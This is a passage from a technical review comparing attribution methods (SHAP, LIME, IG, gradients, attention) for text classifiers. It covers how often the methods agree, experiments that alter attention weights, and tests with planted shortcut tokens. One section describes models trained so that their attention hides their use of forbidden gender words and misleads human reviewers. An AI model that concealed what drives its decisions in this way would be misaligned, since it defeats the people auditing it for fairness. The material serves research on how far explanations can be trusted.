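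$$\tau=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r,$$

so an $r$ of 0.64 corresponds to a tau of 0.44, almost exactly the value they observed. Much of the apparent improvement is a change of units. Neely and colleagues also computed Pearson and Spearman correlations and report similar results to those with tau. On DistilBERT, moreover, Pearson's correlation between DeepLIFT and IG was still only 0.20 to 0.27, so a poor choice of coefficient cannot explain the low agreement on transformers.

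Comparing only the top of each ranking removes the unimportant words more directly. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) did this for a DistilBERT model trained on natural language inference. They compared SHAP, LIME, and both the plain gradient and IG, each with and without multiplication by the input. A fixed $k$ is arbitrary and may cut off a word that scores almost as much as the last one included, or add words that hardly matter, so they let $k$ vary by sentence and method. A token counts as important if its score is higher than those of both neighbours and above the sentence average. This picks out one peak per cluster of high scores, and gave an average of 4.5 tokens for SHAP and 7.3 for IG. Human annotators had marked about four words per example.

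Varying $k$ raised agreement by only 0.02 for Gradient × Input and 0.01 for IG compared with a fixed $k$ of 4, and it did not improve on a fixed $k$ above 5. Larger sets also overlap more by chance, and IG's sets grew from four tokens to seven, so chance may explain some of its gain. The title's claim that the technique "consolidates" disagreement is therefore too strong.

The agreement measure in this work gives a token 1 if both methods select it and 1/2 if only one does, then averages over all the selected tokens. For two methods, this average equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is the Jaccard index, the number of tokens both methods select divided by the number at least one selects. In their later study of phrases, Kamp and colleagues report an average token agreement of 0.61, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.22. SHAP and LIME agree the most, at 0.78, or a Jaccard index of 0.56. Most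 of the disagreement therefore remains when the comparison is restricted to important tokens.

Phrases explain some of the remaining disagreement. The later study shows that the methods systematically select different kinds of words. Punctuation makes up roughly 10% of the top four tokens for IG and both versions that multiply by the input, and less for the other methods. Both sentences in an example normally end in a full stop, so the model can hardly be using full stops to tell the classes apart. Kamp and colleagues suggest that these methods may locate the right part of the sentence without finding the exact word.

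They then examined 1,963 two-word phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", that the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, SHAP and LIME had all highlighted in some way. The plain gradient selected the noun in 99% of them. In about half of those cases, Gradient × Input selected the determiner. Comparing phrases instead of tokens counts these cases as agreement. That seems fair for this task, but it can also hide important differences, such as whether a model relies on "no" or on "fever" in the phrase "no fever".

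### Training a model so that the methods agree

Jukić and colleagues also tried changing the model. They suspected that the methods disagree because an LSTM's hidden states become too similar to one another, so that each represents the whole sentence more than its own word. They tested two penalties during training: conicity, which discourages hidden states from pointing in the same direction, and tying, which keeps each hidden state close to its word's embedding. For each penalty, they chose the strongest setting that lowered F1 on validation data by no more than three points.

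| BiLSTM task | Mean tau, no penalty | With conicity | With tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| SST sentiment | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Type of question | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| IMDB sentiment | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Each figure averages six pairs of methods. One pair, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, had a tau of 1.00 on every BiLSTM task before any penalty, which raises the averages in the first column. Without that pair, the 0.37 for question types would be 0.24. On DistilBERT, tying raised the mean tau from 0.18 to 0.36 on the subjectivity task and from 0.15 to 0.33 on SST. Conicity also raised it on the subjectivity task but left it unchanged on SST.

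Tying pushes a BiLSTM towards Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, where each state depends on one word. With fewer interactions between words, the methods disagree less, as the results on additive models would predict. The experiment is good evidence that disagreement depends on the model as well as on the methods. It does not help someone who already has a trained classifier, because the penalised model is a different model and its explanations may not apply to the original. The higher agreement also does not show that the scores are more accurate, because the four methods are closely related and could share an error.

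The absolute numbers also depend on the software settings. On DistilBERT, Jukić and colleagues found a tau of 0.16 to 0.28 between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, whereas Neely and colleagues found 0.45 to 0.60 for the same methods and architecture. Both teams used the Captum library. Differences in datasets, training and baselines could contribute to the gap.

### A newer transformer

Most of these figures come from BiLSTMs and DistilBERT, which are small by current standards. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, studied a transformer with about 400 million parameters. Without any training on the task, the model judged how strongly each medical abstract implied descriptions of five categories, such as "neoplasms" or "cardiovascular", and predicted the category whose descriptions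 were best supported.

They compared SHAP, LIME, leave-one-out with a mask token, Gradient × Input, and gradient-weighted attention from the last layer. For each method they took the 20 tokens with the largest absolute scores, then computed the Jaccard index for every pair of methods. The average was 0.27, which means that two methods shared about 43% of their top 20 tokens. SHAP and LIME agreed most, with an average of 0.31, and SHAP and gradient-weighted attention agreed least, with 0.19. These values are well above chance. If an abstract has 200 tokens, two random sets of 20 share two tokens on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.05. The observed values are also close to the 0.22 on DistilBERT, although the text lengths, methods and number of selected tokens differ.

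This evidence is thin because the comparison covers only five abstracts, one per category. For SHAP and leave-one-out, the index ranged from 0.06 on one abstract to 0.50 on another. Two sets of 20 distinct tokens cannot produce some of the reported values, such as 0.036, so some sets must have been smaller, perhaps because the same word occurred twice. The study includes neither IG nor attention rollout. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) compared both with SHAP on DistilBERT and preferred IG, but judged the results by eye and reported no correlations.

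Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues also conclude that the methods agree more where the model predicts better. Average agreement was 0.33 on an abstract from the neoplasm category, where the model found 86% of cases, and 0.17 on one from the general category, where it found 6%. They propose treating disagreement as a warning that a prediction is unreliable. With only one abstract per category, however, the difference could come from the particular texts. Jukić and colleagues, who used whole test sets, found the opposite tendency, with the methods agreeing less on examples that were easy for the model to learn than on ambiguous ones. The proposal needs testing on many texts before disagreement can be considered a dependable sign of an unreliable prediction.

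### Agreement as evidence that an explanation is right

Jain and Wallace's test led other researchers, in several papers, to cite a higher correlation between attention and another method as evidence that a new form of attention was more faithful. Neely and colleagues argue against this practice because correlation with an established method can validate an explanation only if the established method is right, and the established methods do not agree with one another. They also object that the practice assumes a single ideal ranking. In one of their examples, a model must decide whether "But there are many more who still need our help" implies "10,000 people still need our help". If the model's answer depends on a mismatch between "many more" and "10,000", there is no obvious reason to rank either above the other. The mean tau between methods on this example was 0.05.

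Jukić and colleagues argue instead that one trained model can have only one ranking of its inputs for a given decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. The small functions given earlier are counterexamples. For $a+b-ab+0.2c$, leave-one-out ranks $c$ first and SHAP ranks it last, and both scores are exact. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one input, while SHAP divides the total among all the inputs. Disagreement implies an error only when two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, as GradientSHAP and IG are when they share one baseline.

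Kamp and colleagues make a more careful case for agreement. They reason that a scientific finding is more likely to be correct when researchers reach it by different means, so a method that disagrees with the majority is more likely to be unfaithful. They therefore suspect IG and Gradient × Input, which often matched other methods no better than randomly shuffled scores did. This reasoning requires the methods to be independent, and they concede that some correlate by design. SHAP and LIME, their best-matched pair, both hide tokens and record how the output changes. If the model behaves oddly on sentences with missing words, both methods' scores will be distorted in the same way. IG never removes a single word while leaving the others intact, so it can disagree with the majority without being wrong.

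Neely and colleagues recommend that practitioners try several methods and have people check which explanation fits their intuition about the task, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. Relying on human judgment replaces one doubtful standard with another, because it measures whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Of the 25, 21 counted different top features as disagreement, 19 counted different signs, and 18 counted a different order among the top features. One described two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards refusal or against it. The team recruited through the explainability groups of three American companies, so these figures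 describe specialists rather than data scientists in general.

A second study asked how people choose when explanations conflict. It also had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, and 12 of the 25 had taken part in the interviews. Each saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network that uses seven features, such as age and number of prior offences, to predict whether a criminal defendant will be rated high risk. The researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, and in 68% of responses participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When a conflict involved KernelSHAP, participants chose it 67% of the time, while they chose Gradient × Input only 7% of the time.

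The participants' reasons had little to do with the model being explained. About a third of the reasons cited a method's theory, its stability or how recent it was. Another third said that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had seen explanations disagree in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method or the easiest one to implement. Five had no clear way to resolve the disagreement, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was.

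## Experiments that change the attention weights

Rank correlations can show that attention weights disagree with other scores, but not which score is wrong. A more direct test is to change the weights and check whether the prediction changes. If a classifier labels a film review negative because it attends to the word "waste", moving that attention to other words should change the prediction. In 2019 several teams ran such experiments, mostly on recurrent models with a single attention layer, and drew conflicting conclusions. They disagreed more about which changes to the weights make a fair test than about the measurements.

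### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights in two ways, using the classifiers from their correlation study. In the first, they ran the encoder on a text, kept its hidden states, and shuffled the attention weights among the positions. They did this 100 times per text and took the median change in the class probabilities.

In the second, an optimiser searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the class probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). Jain and Wallace measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

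$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\tilde\alpha)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\alpha\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\alpha+\tilde\alpha),$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when the two sets have no position in common.

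In one negative film review, the original attention weights were highest on "waste", and the model's output was 0.01, a near-certain negative prediction. Adversarial weights that were highest on "was" gave the same output, and shuffling the weights changed it by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output, so a heatmap of the original weights would mislead a reader.

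In most datasets, shuffling the attention weights barely changed the predictions for many texts with one large weight, and the search often found alternative weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. The main exception was the positive class in the diabetes notes, where shuffling changed predictions a lot and the search found only weights fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace attribute this to the few tokens that almost determine a positive diagnosis. Negative diabetes cases followed the general pattern.

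The arithmetic of an attention layer explains part of this. The raw score is $s=\sum_t\alpha_t c_t$, where $c_t$ is what position $t$ would contribute if it had all the attention. New weights $\tilde\alpha$ can change the score by at most

$$|\tilde s-s|\le\Bigl(\max_t c_t-\min_t c_t\Bigr)\cdot\tfrac12\sum_t|\tilde\alpha_t-\alpha_t|.$$

If every $c_t$ lies between 2.0 and 2.2, no redistribution of attention can move the score by more than 0.2. Shuffling the weights therefore tests whether the hidden states differ in the evidence they carry. In a bidirectional LSTM they may differ little, because the state at "was" can contain information about "waste". Both heatmaps could then reflect the same word, and deleting "waste" might still change the prediction.

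The adversarial search is a weaker test because it almost always has a solution. Suppose three positions have $c_t$ values of 3, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a score of 2, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1, although the two patterns do not overlap. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so 178 weights can vary freely while the search has to preserve only one number. The tolerance of 0.01 also allows larger changes in the raw score when the model is confident. The raw score can rise by about 0.04 at a probability of 0.50, but at a probability of 0.01 it can rise by 0.70 or fall by any amount.

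### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but not the conclusions that Jain and Wallace drew from changing the weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained model would produce the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides one of several possible explanations, and that finding another does not make the first false.

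The first objection is strong against the adversarial search, which can choose a different way to change the attention weights for each text. It is weaker against shuffling, because the output layer is a fixed function of the attention weights and the hidden states, and it is reasonable to test whether its output depends on the weights by shuffling them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests and ran them on six of the two-class datasets. The table gives the F1 scores from three of the tests.

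| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, uniform attention | LSTM, trained adversary | Guide, uniform weights | Guide, LSTM's weights | Guide, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
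| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – | – |

**Uniform weights.** "Attention is not not Explanation" trained a version of each model with attention frozen at equal weights. This lowered F1 by less than 0.01 on SST and the two news datasets. The paper dropped the news datasets from its later tests, on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case. This excludes 20 Newsgroups, where attention had its lowest correlation with gradients, from the evidence against attention. However, the test compares two separately trained models. A model trained with uniform weights may do equally well even if the original model relies on its learned weights.

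Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, to see how much attention weights vary without any manipulation. The weights hardly varied on SST, but they varied so much on negative diabetes cases that the large divergences Jain and Wallace had found there look less remarkable.

**Trained adversaries.** They then trained whole models to imitate the original model's predictions with different attention. For each text the loss was

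$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original model and TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities. A larger $\lambda$ gives more reward for different attention. Because one set of parameters has to work for every text, this answers the objection to the per-text search.

On all four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries with an average divergence above 0.4 and almost no loss of F1. The table shows the best of these. When the attention had to move further, F1 fell more on some datasets than on others. On IMDB, an adversary with a divergence of 0.615 still had an F1 of 0.905. On the diabetes notes, the F1 of an adversary with a divergence of 0.646 fell to 0.690, below that of the model with uniform attention. On SST, the attention could move almost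 anywhere with little loss of F1. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be manipulated, but that the per-text search makes this look much easier than it is.

**Using the weights in a simpler model.** The last test used a small network that processes each word separately and averages the results with fixed weights taken from another model. On all four datasets, the LSTM's weights worked better than uniform weights and better than weights the small network learned for itself. The adversaries' weights did much worse on every dataset except the anaemia notes. These adversaries all used $\lambda=0.001$, so they are different models from those in the fourth column. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anaemia result to a less divergent adversary and to a dataset of mostly positive cases, which tend to contain a few indicative words.

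The guide test is good evidence that ordinary attention tends to find informative words, but it does not show that the LSTM relied on them. The IMDB adversary had an F1 of 0.905, yet the small network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, worse than with uniform weights. An LSTM can therefore predict well while attending to positions whose own words are of little use to a simple model, presumably because the hidden states there contain information from other words. The weights also come from a model that has read the whole text, so they may help the small network partly because they reflect context rather than word importance.

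The diabetes notes provide the strongest evidence for attention, since uniform weights lowered F1 by 0.069 and extreme adversaries lost accuracy. The SST results mostly support Jain and Wallace, even though attention was stable across seeds. The results for IMDB and the anaemia notes are mixed, because learned attention helped but large changes to it barely reduced performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that the adversaries should worry anyone who wants attention to give one true, faithful account of a prediction.

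### Removing weights until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention ranks the hidden states correctly, regardless of which words those states represent. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Their models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models attended over all the words of a text, while hierarchical models first combined the words into sentence representations and then attended over those.

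Removing the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But even when the two weights differed by 0.4, removing either one often had almost the same effect. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the class predicted by the hierarchical recurrent models, even though these models typically attend over ten sentences or fewer.

As in the averaging encoder, removing position $t$ lowers the raw score by $\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}(c_t-s)$. If the score is 2, removing a position with weight 0.6 and a $c_t$ of 2.1 lowers it by 0.15, while removing one with weight 0.1 and a $c_t$ of 5 lowers it by 0.33. Removing a position with a large weight therefore has little effect when the other positions carry the same evidence.

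Serrano and Smith then removed hidden states one after another, from the top of a ranking down, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four rankings:

- the attention weight;
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to the weight;
- the product of weight and gradient;
- a random order.

Removing positions in order of attention weight usually changed the prediction after fewer removals than a random order, but after more than ordering by the gradient. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the texts on which the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of these models, the gradient needed fewer on more than half of all texts. The product of the two often did slightly better than the gradient. This fits the fact that, for the raw score, the gradient is $c_t$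 and the product is $\alpha_t c_t$, the position's actual contribution. The test favours the gradient in one respect, because it counts only changes in the predicted class, and a high attention weight may mark evidence for another class, as Serrano and Smith acknowledge.

In recurrent models that attend over words, the decision often changed only after most of the hidden states were removed. Far fewer removals were needed in convolutional models, where each state depends on at most two neighbours on either side, and fewer still in models with no encoder. In the models with no encoder, attention ranked the positions about as well as the gradient or better. Part of the problem therefore comes from the recurrent encoder, which spreads the evidence over many positions before the attention layer is applied.

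### Models trained to hide what they use

If an encoder can move evidence between positions, a developer can exploit this to make a model look innocent. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, added a penalty to the training loss,

$$\mathcal R=-\lambda\log\bigl(1-\alpha^{\top}m\bigr),$$

where $m$ is 1 for a list of forbidden words and 0 for the rest. The penalty grows as attention to the forbidden words increases, but the model remains free to use them. In one task the model told physicians from surgeons by their biographies, and the forbidden words were those that reveal gender. In another it had to identify the person's gender, with pronouns forbidden. In a third it judged the sentiment of a film review followed by an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence, and the entire review was forbidden.

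| Task and model | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary model: accuracy, attention to them | Penalised model: accuracy, attention to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4%, 50.3% | 96.4%, 0.08% |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100%, 96.8% | 100%, under 0.000001% |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9%, 77.7% | 60.6%, 0.04% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8%, 96.2% | 90.7%, under 0.01% |

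Except for the BiLSTM on sentiment, the models kept their accuracy while their attention to the forbidden words fell almost to zero. The BiLSTM lost accuracy on that task, and Pruthi and colleagues think it has too few parameters to both classify accurately and avoid attending to the forbidden words. For BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, the attention figures are for the head that attends most to those words.

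Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways a model can use words that receive little or no attention. The BiLSTM passed information from pronouns to neighbouring positions, so it still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases when the researchers set its attention to the pronouns to exactly zero. A simpler model that attends directly to word embeddings cannot pass information between positions, and the same change reduced its accuracy to about 50%. It had instead learned pronoun embeddings with larger norms, which compensated for their tiny attention weights.

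The manipulated attention also misled people, though only three graduate students took part. When they saw the ordinary BiLSTM's attention on the occupation task, they judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. They judged that it had influenced none of the penalised model's predictions, and they rated that model's highlights almost as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). These models were trained to deceive, so they are weak evidence of how often attention hides the words a model uses after ordinary training. But they show that low attention to a word does not prove that the model ignored it, which matters if a regulator accepts heatmaps as evidence of fairness.

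### Making the hidden states more distinct

Another approach is to change the model, rather than the explanation, so that each hidden state stays closer to its own word. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured the similarity of the hidden states by their conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 in ordinary LSTMs, in most cases far above the level for random directions. They then trained a "diversity" LSTM with a penalty on conicity, which reduced it to between 0.04 and 0.24.

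Shuffling the attention weights then changed the output substantially. The Pearson correlation between attention and IG rose on 12 of 13 datasets, including IMDB (0.68 to 0.78), Yelp (0.40 to 0.79), the diabetes notes (0.55 to 0.69) and the anaemia notes (0.43 to 0.66), and fell on SNLI (0.38 to 0.26). This count excludes Amazon reviews, for which the published table repeats the figures for plain gradients. On Yelp, where punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens, attention to it dropped from 28.6% to 3.1%.

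Accuracy fell only slightly on most text classification tasks, but many of these tasks hardly need context. On IMDB, a network that reads each word separately scored 88.3%, compared with 88.5% for the diversity LSTM and 89.5% for the ordinary LSTM. On questions about CNN articles, where context matters much more, the penalty reduced accuracy from 63.1% to 58.2%. As with the penalties that Jukić and colleagues tested, the better explanations apply only to the model trained with the penalty.

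Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, replaced the softmax with functions that set many attention weights to exactly zero. On IMDB, attention correlated less with the importance of the input words as the weights became sparser. It matched the importance of the hidden states much better. They also measured how evenly each hidden state depended on the input words, on a scale from 0 (one word) to 1 (all words equally). For a BiLSTM with ordinary attention, the average was 0.71 on IMDB and 0.93 on SST, so a model that attends to only a few positions can still be using information from many words.

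### Adding value vectors and gradients

For a transformer that is already trained, the usual way to improve attention weights as an explanation is to combine them with other parts of the model's computation. An attention head adds up transformed vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so a position's effect depends on the length of its vector as well as its weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

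Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore score each position by the length of what it adds to the output,

$$\bigl\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\bigr\|,\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O,$$

where $W^V$, $b^V$ and $W^O$ are the head's learned value and output parameters. They applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Raw weights were very high for SEP, a token that marks the end of a passage, but its vectors were short, and the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. Commas and full stops showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Much of the attention to these tokens thus had little effect on the head's output.

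Like the raw weight, this length has no sign and does not depend on the class. It should detect the model that offset low attention with long embeddings, but not the BiLSTM that moved its evidence to other words.

Gradients supply the missing link to the class. Chefer and colleagues introduced the standard form of gradient-weighted attention in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021). As Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, write it for a classifier, each layer has the matrix

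$$\bar A^{(l)}=I+\mathbb E_h\Bigl[\bigl(\nabla A^{(l,h)}\bigr)^{+}\odot A^{(l,h)}\Bigr],\qquad R=\bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(1)}.$$

Here $\nabla A^{(l,h)}$ is the gradient of the class's raw score with respect to the weights of head $h$ in layer $l$. The plus sign sets negative gradients to zero, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\mathbb E_h$ averages over heads. As in rollout, the CLS row of $R$ gives one score per token. Suppose one head gives a token a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of −0.5, and another gives it a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 1.5. The token's average raw weight is 0.4, but its gradient-weighted score in that layer is $(0+0.2\times1.5)/2=0.15$. The 0.6 weight contributes nothing because more attention there would lower the class score.

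Eggen and colleagues recently compared explanations for BERT text classifiers by comprehensiveness, the average drop in the predicted class's probability after masking the top-ranked tokens. They tested the CLS-based scores described earlier, averaged over layers and heads, with and without the gradients.

| Ranking | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Raw attention from CLS | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
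| Gradient-weighted attention from CLS | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| Gradient-weighted attention between all tokens | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Gradient weighting improved the CLS rankings on every dataset and brought them close to SHAP, using one forward and one backward pass. The choice of attention weights matters as much. On IMDb, raw attention from CLS did better than gradient-weighted attention between all tokens. SHAP had the better average sufficiency on all three datasets, though the difference on SST-2 was tiny. These methods average over layers instead of multiplying them, so the results support gradient weighting in general more than Chefer and colleagues' exact formula.

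Scores that discard negative gradients cannot show evidence against a class. Cui and colleagues tried keeping negative gradients in an image transformer. In pictures with two kinds of animal, this marked one as evidence for the chosen class and the other as evidence against it, but in pictures with only one kind, the maps became hard to interpret. With absolute gradients, the maps could no longer tell classes apart. Their evidence consists of example images, so it is unclear which version would work best on text or hospital records.

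### From one attention layer to many heads

In a model with one attention layer over an LSTM, the raw attention weight does not account for $c_t$ or for which words produced the hidden state. The experiments show that both omissions matter in trained models, though less when a few words determine the class or when the encoder mixes in little context.

Mixing also occurs in transformers. Hidden states in Meister and colleagues' transformers with ordinary attention scored between 0.48 and 0.76 on their scale. Pruthi and colleagues showed that low attention to a word does not prove that BERT ignores it either, even though they blocked attention between the forbidden words and the rest of the text in every layer.

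The shuffling, seed and guide experiments do not carry over so directly to transformers. Changing the weights in one layer changes the vectors from which later layers compute their own weights, so an experimenter has to decide whether to let the later weights change too. The residual connections also carry each token's vector past the attention heads. Alternative weights are in principle even easier to find, because BERT's 144 heads have about 2.3 million weights that can vary freely for a text of 128 tokens. But no trained model would produce most combinations of these weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too.

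A transformer may also need its learned attention far more than these LSTMs did, as DistilBERT did on MNLI in Neely and colleagues' study. Eggen and colleagues' results suggest that gradient weighting makes a transformer's attention more useful for ranking the input, but this method measures the effect of small changes in attention. Testing whether the prediction would stay the same without a particular word requires removing that word.

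## Tests on sequences where the right answer is known

For a classifier trained on ordinary data, nobody knows the correct ranking of its inputs, so when two attribution methods disagree there is nothing to check them against. Researchers can instead construct data with a planted cue that determines the class, check that the trained model classifies by it, and see which methods rank the cue first.

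### Planting a shortcut in a text classifier

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, designed such a test for developers who suspect that a model has learned a shortcut, a simple rule that works on the training data but may fail elsewhere. For example, BERT models trained on film reviews learn to ignore most of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The team planted three kinds of shortcut, using made-up tokens that occur nowhere in the original texts:

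- single token: one token means class 0 and another means class 1;
- token in context: the same two tokens indicate the class only if a third special token is also in the text;
- ordered pair: both class tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the class.

To make a training example, they took a text from the original data, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule, regardless of what the text said. These examples enlarged the training set by 20%. The other texts kept their real labels, so the model still had to learn the original task. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted only one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, to discourage the model from reacting to a single token.

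They used short film reviews (SST-2), longer ones (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. For each of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, they trained a bidirectional LSTM and BERT, then checked that the models had learned the rule. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, every model was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on the original test texts fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points or less. The results were very similar when the shortcut always contradicted the text's real label, which is good evidence that the shortcut outweighed the other words.

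The main measure is precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that appear in the top $k$, where $k$ is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to read, on average, to find all the shortcut's tokens. The table gives precision for SST-2, IMDB and the toxicity comments, in that order.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
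|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient | 0.95, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 |
| LSTM, Gradient × Input | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 |
| LSTM, IG | 1.00, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.95 | 0.83, 0.80, 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.66, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.66 |
| BERT, gradient | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| BERT, Gradient × Input | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
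| BERT, IG | 0.71, 0.99, 0.70 | 0.58, 0.64, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |

The gradient score here is the length of each token's gradient vector. The IG rows use logits, with a baseline of zeros for the LSTM and mask tokens for BERT. LIME used 3,000 masked versions of each text. For comparison, a random ranking on the LSTM has a precision of 0.10 or less.

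The best method depends on the model. The plain gradient is almost perfect on BERT, with a mean rank of 1 or 2 throughout, but on the LSTM it usually ranks only one of the two tokens near the top. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. A method that finds the single token may still do poorly on the harder shortcuts. On the LSTM trained on IMDB, Gradient × Input has a precision of 1.00 for the single token but 0.35 for the token in context.

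In that last case the mean rank is 212, worse than the 161 of a random ranking, so one of the two tokens must often rank near the bottom. The test ranks tokens by signed score, which puts a token with a large negative score last, although by absolute size it would be near the top. The gradient's length is never negative, so it cannot fail in this way. Some of its advantage on BERT may come from this difference.

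An explanation with a precision of 0.5 may also be correct. Every text in the shortcut test set contains the complete shortcut, so a model that reacted to only one of the two tokens could still reach 100% accuracy. Training on texts that contain only one of the tokens makes this less likely, but the accuracy check does not rule it out. For the LSTM, however, LIME usually ranks both tokens in the top two, which suggests that both affect the output.

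Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP or score attention weights, although their LSTM has an attention layer. LIME is the closest of their methods to KernelSHAP, and it needed many samples. For the single token in toxicity comments, its precision on BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 masked texts to 0.98 with 1,000. Precision also depended on the replacement token. On SST-2 with the token in context, it was 0.88 with BERT's "unknown word" token and 0.62 with its mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the mask token never appeared when BERT was trained on the task.

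### How far IG depends on its settings

Changing the baseline can make IG look like a good method or a useless one. These are its precisions on BERT:

| Baseline and output | SST-2, single token | IMDB, single token | SST-2, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, logit | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Padding token, logit | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Mask token, logit | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Mask token, probability | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

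No baseline is best in every column. Using probabilities instead of logits has the largest effect on the single token in toxicity comments, where it lowers precision with the mask baseline from 0.70 to 0.28. A confident model's probability barely changes along much of the line from baseline to input, so a few points on the line determine most of the scores.

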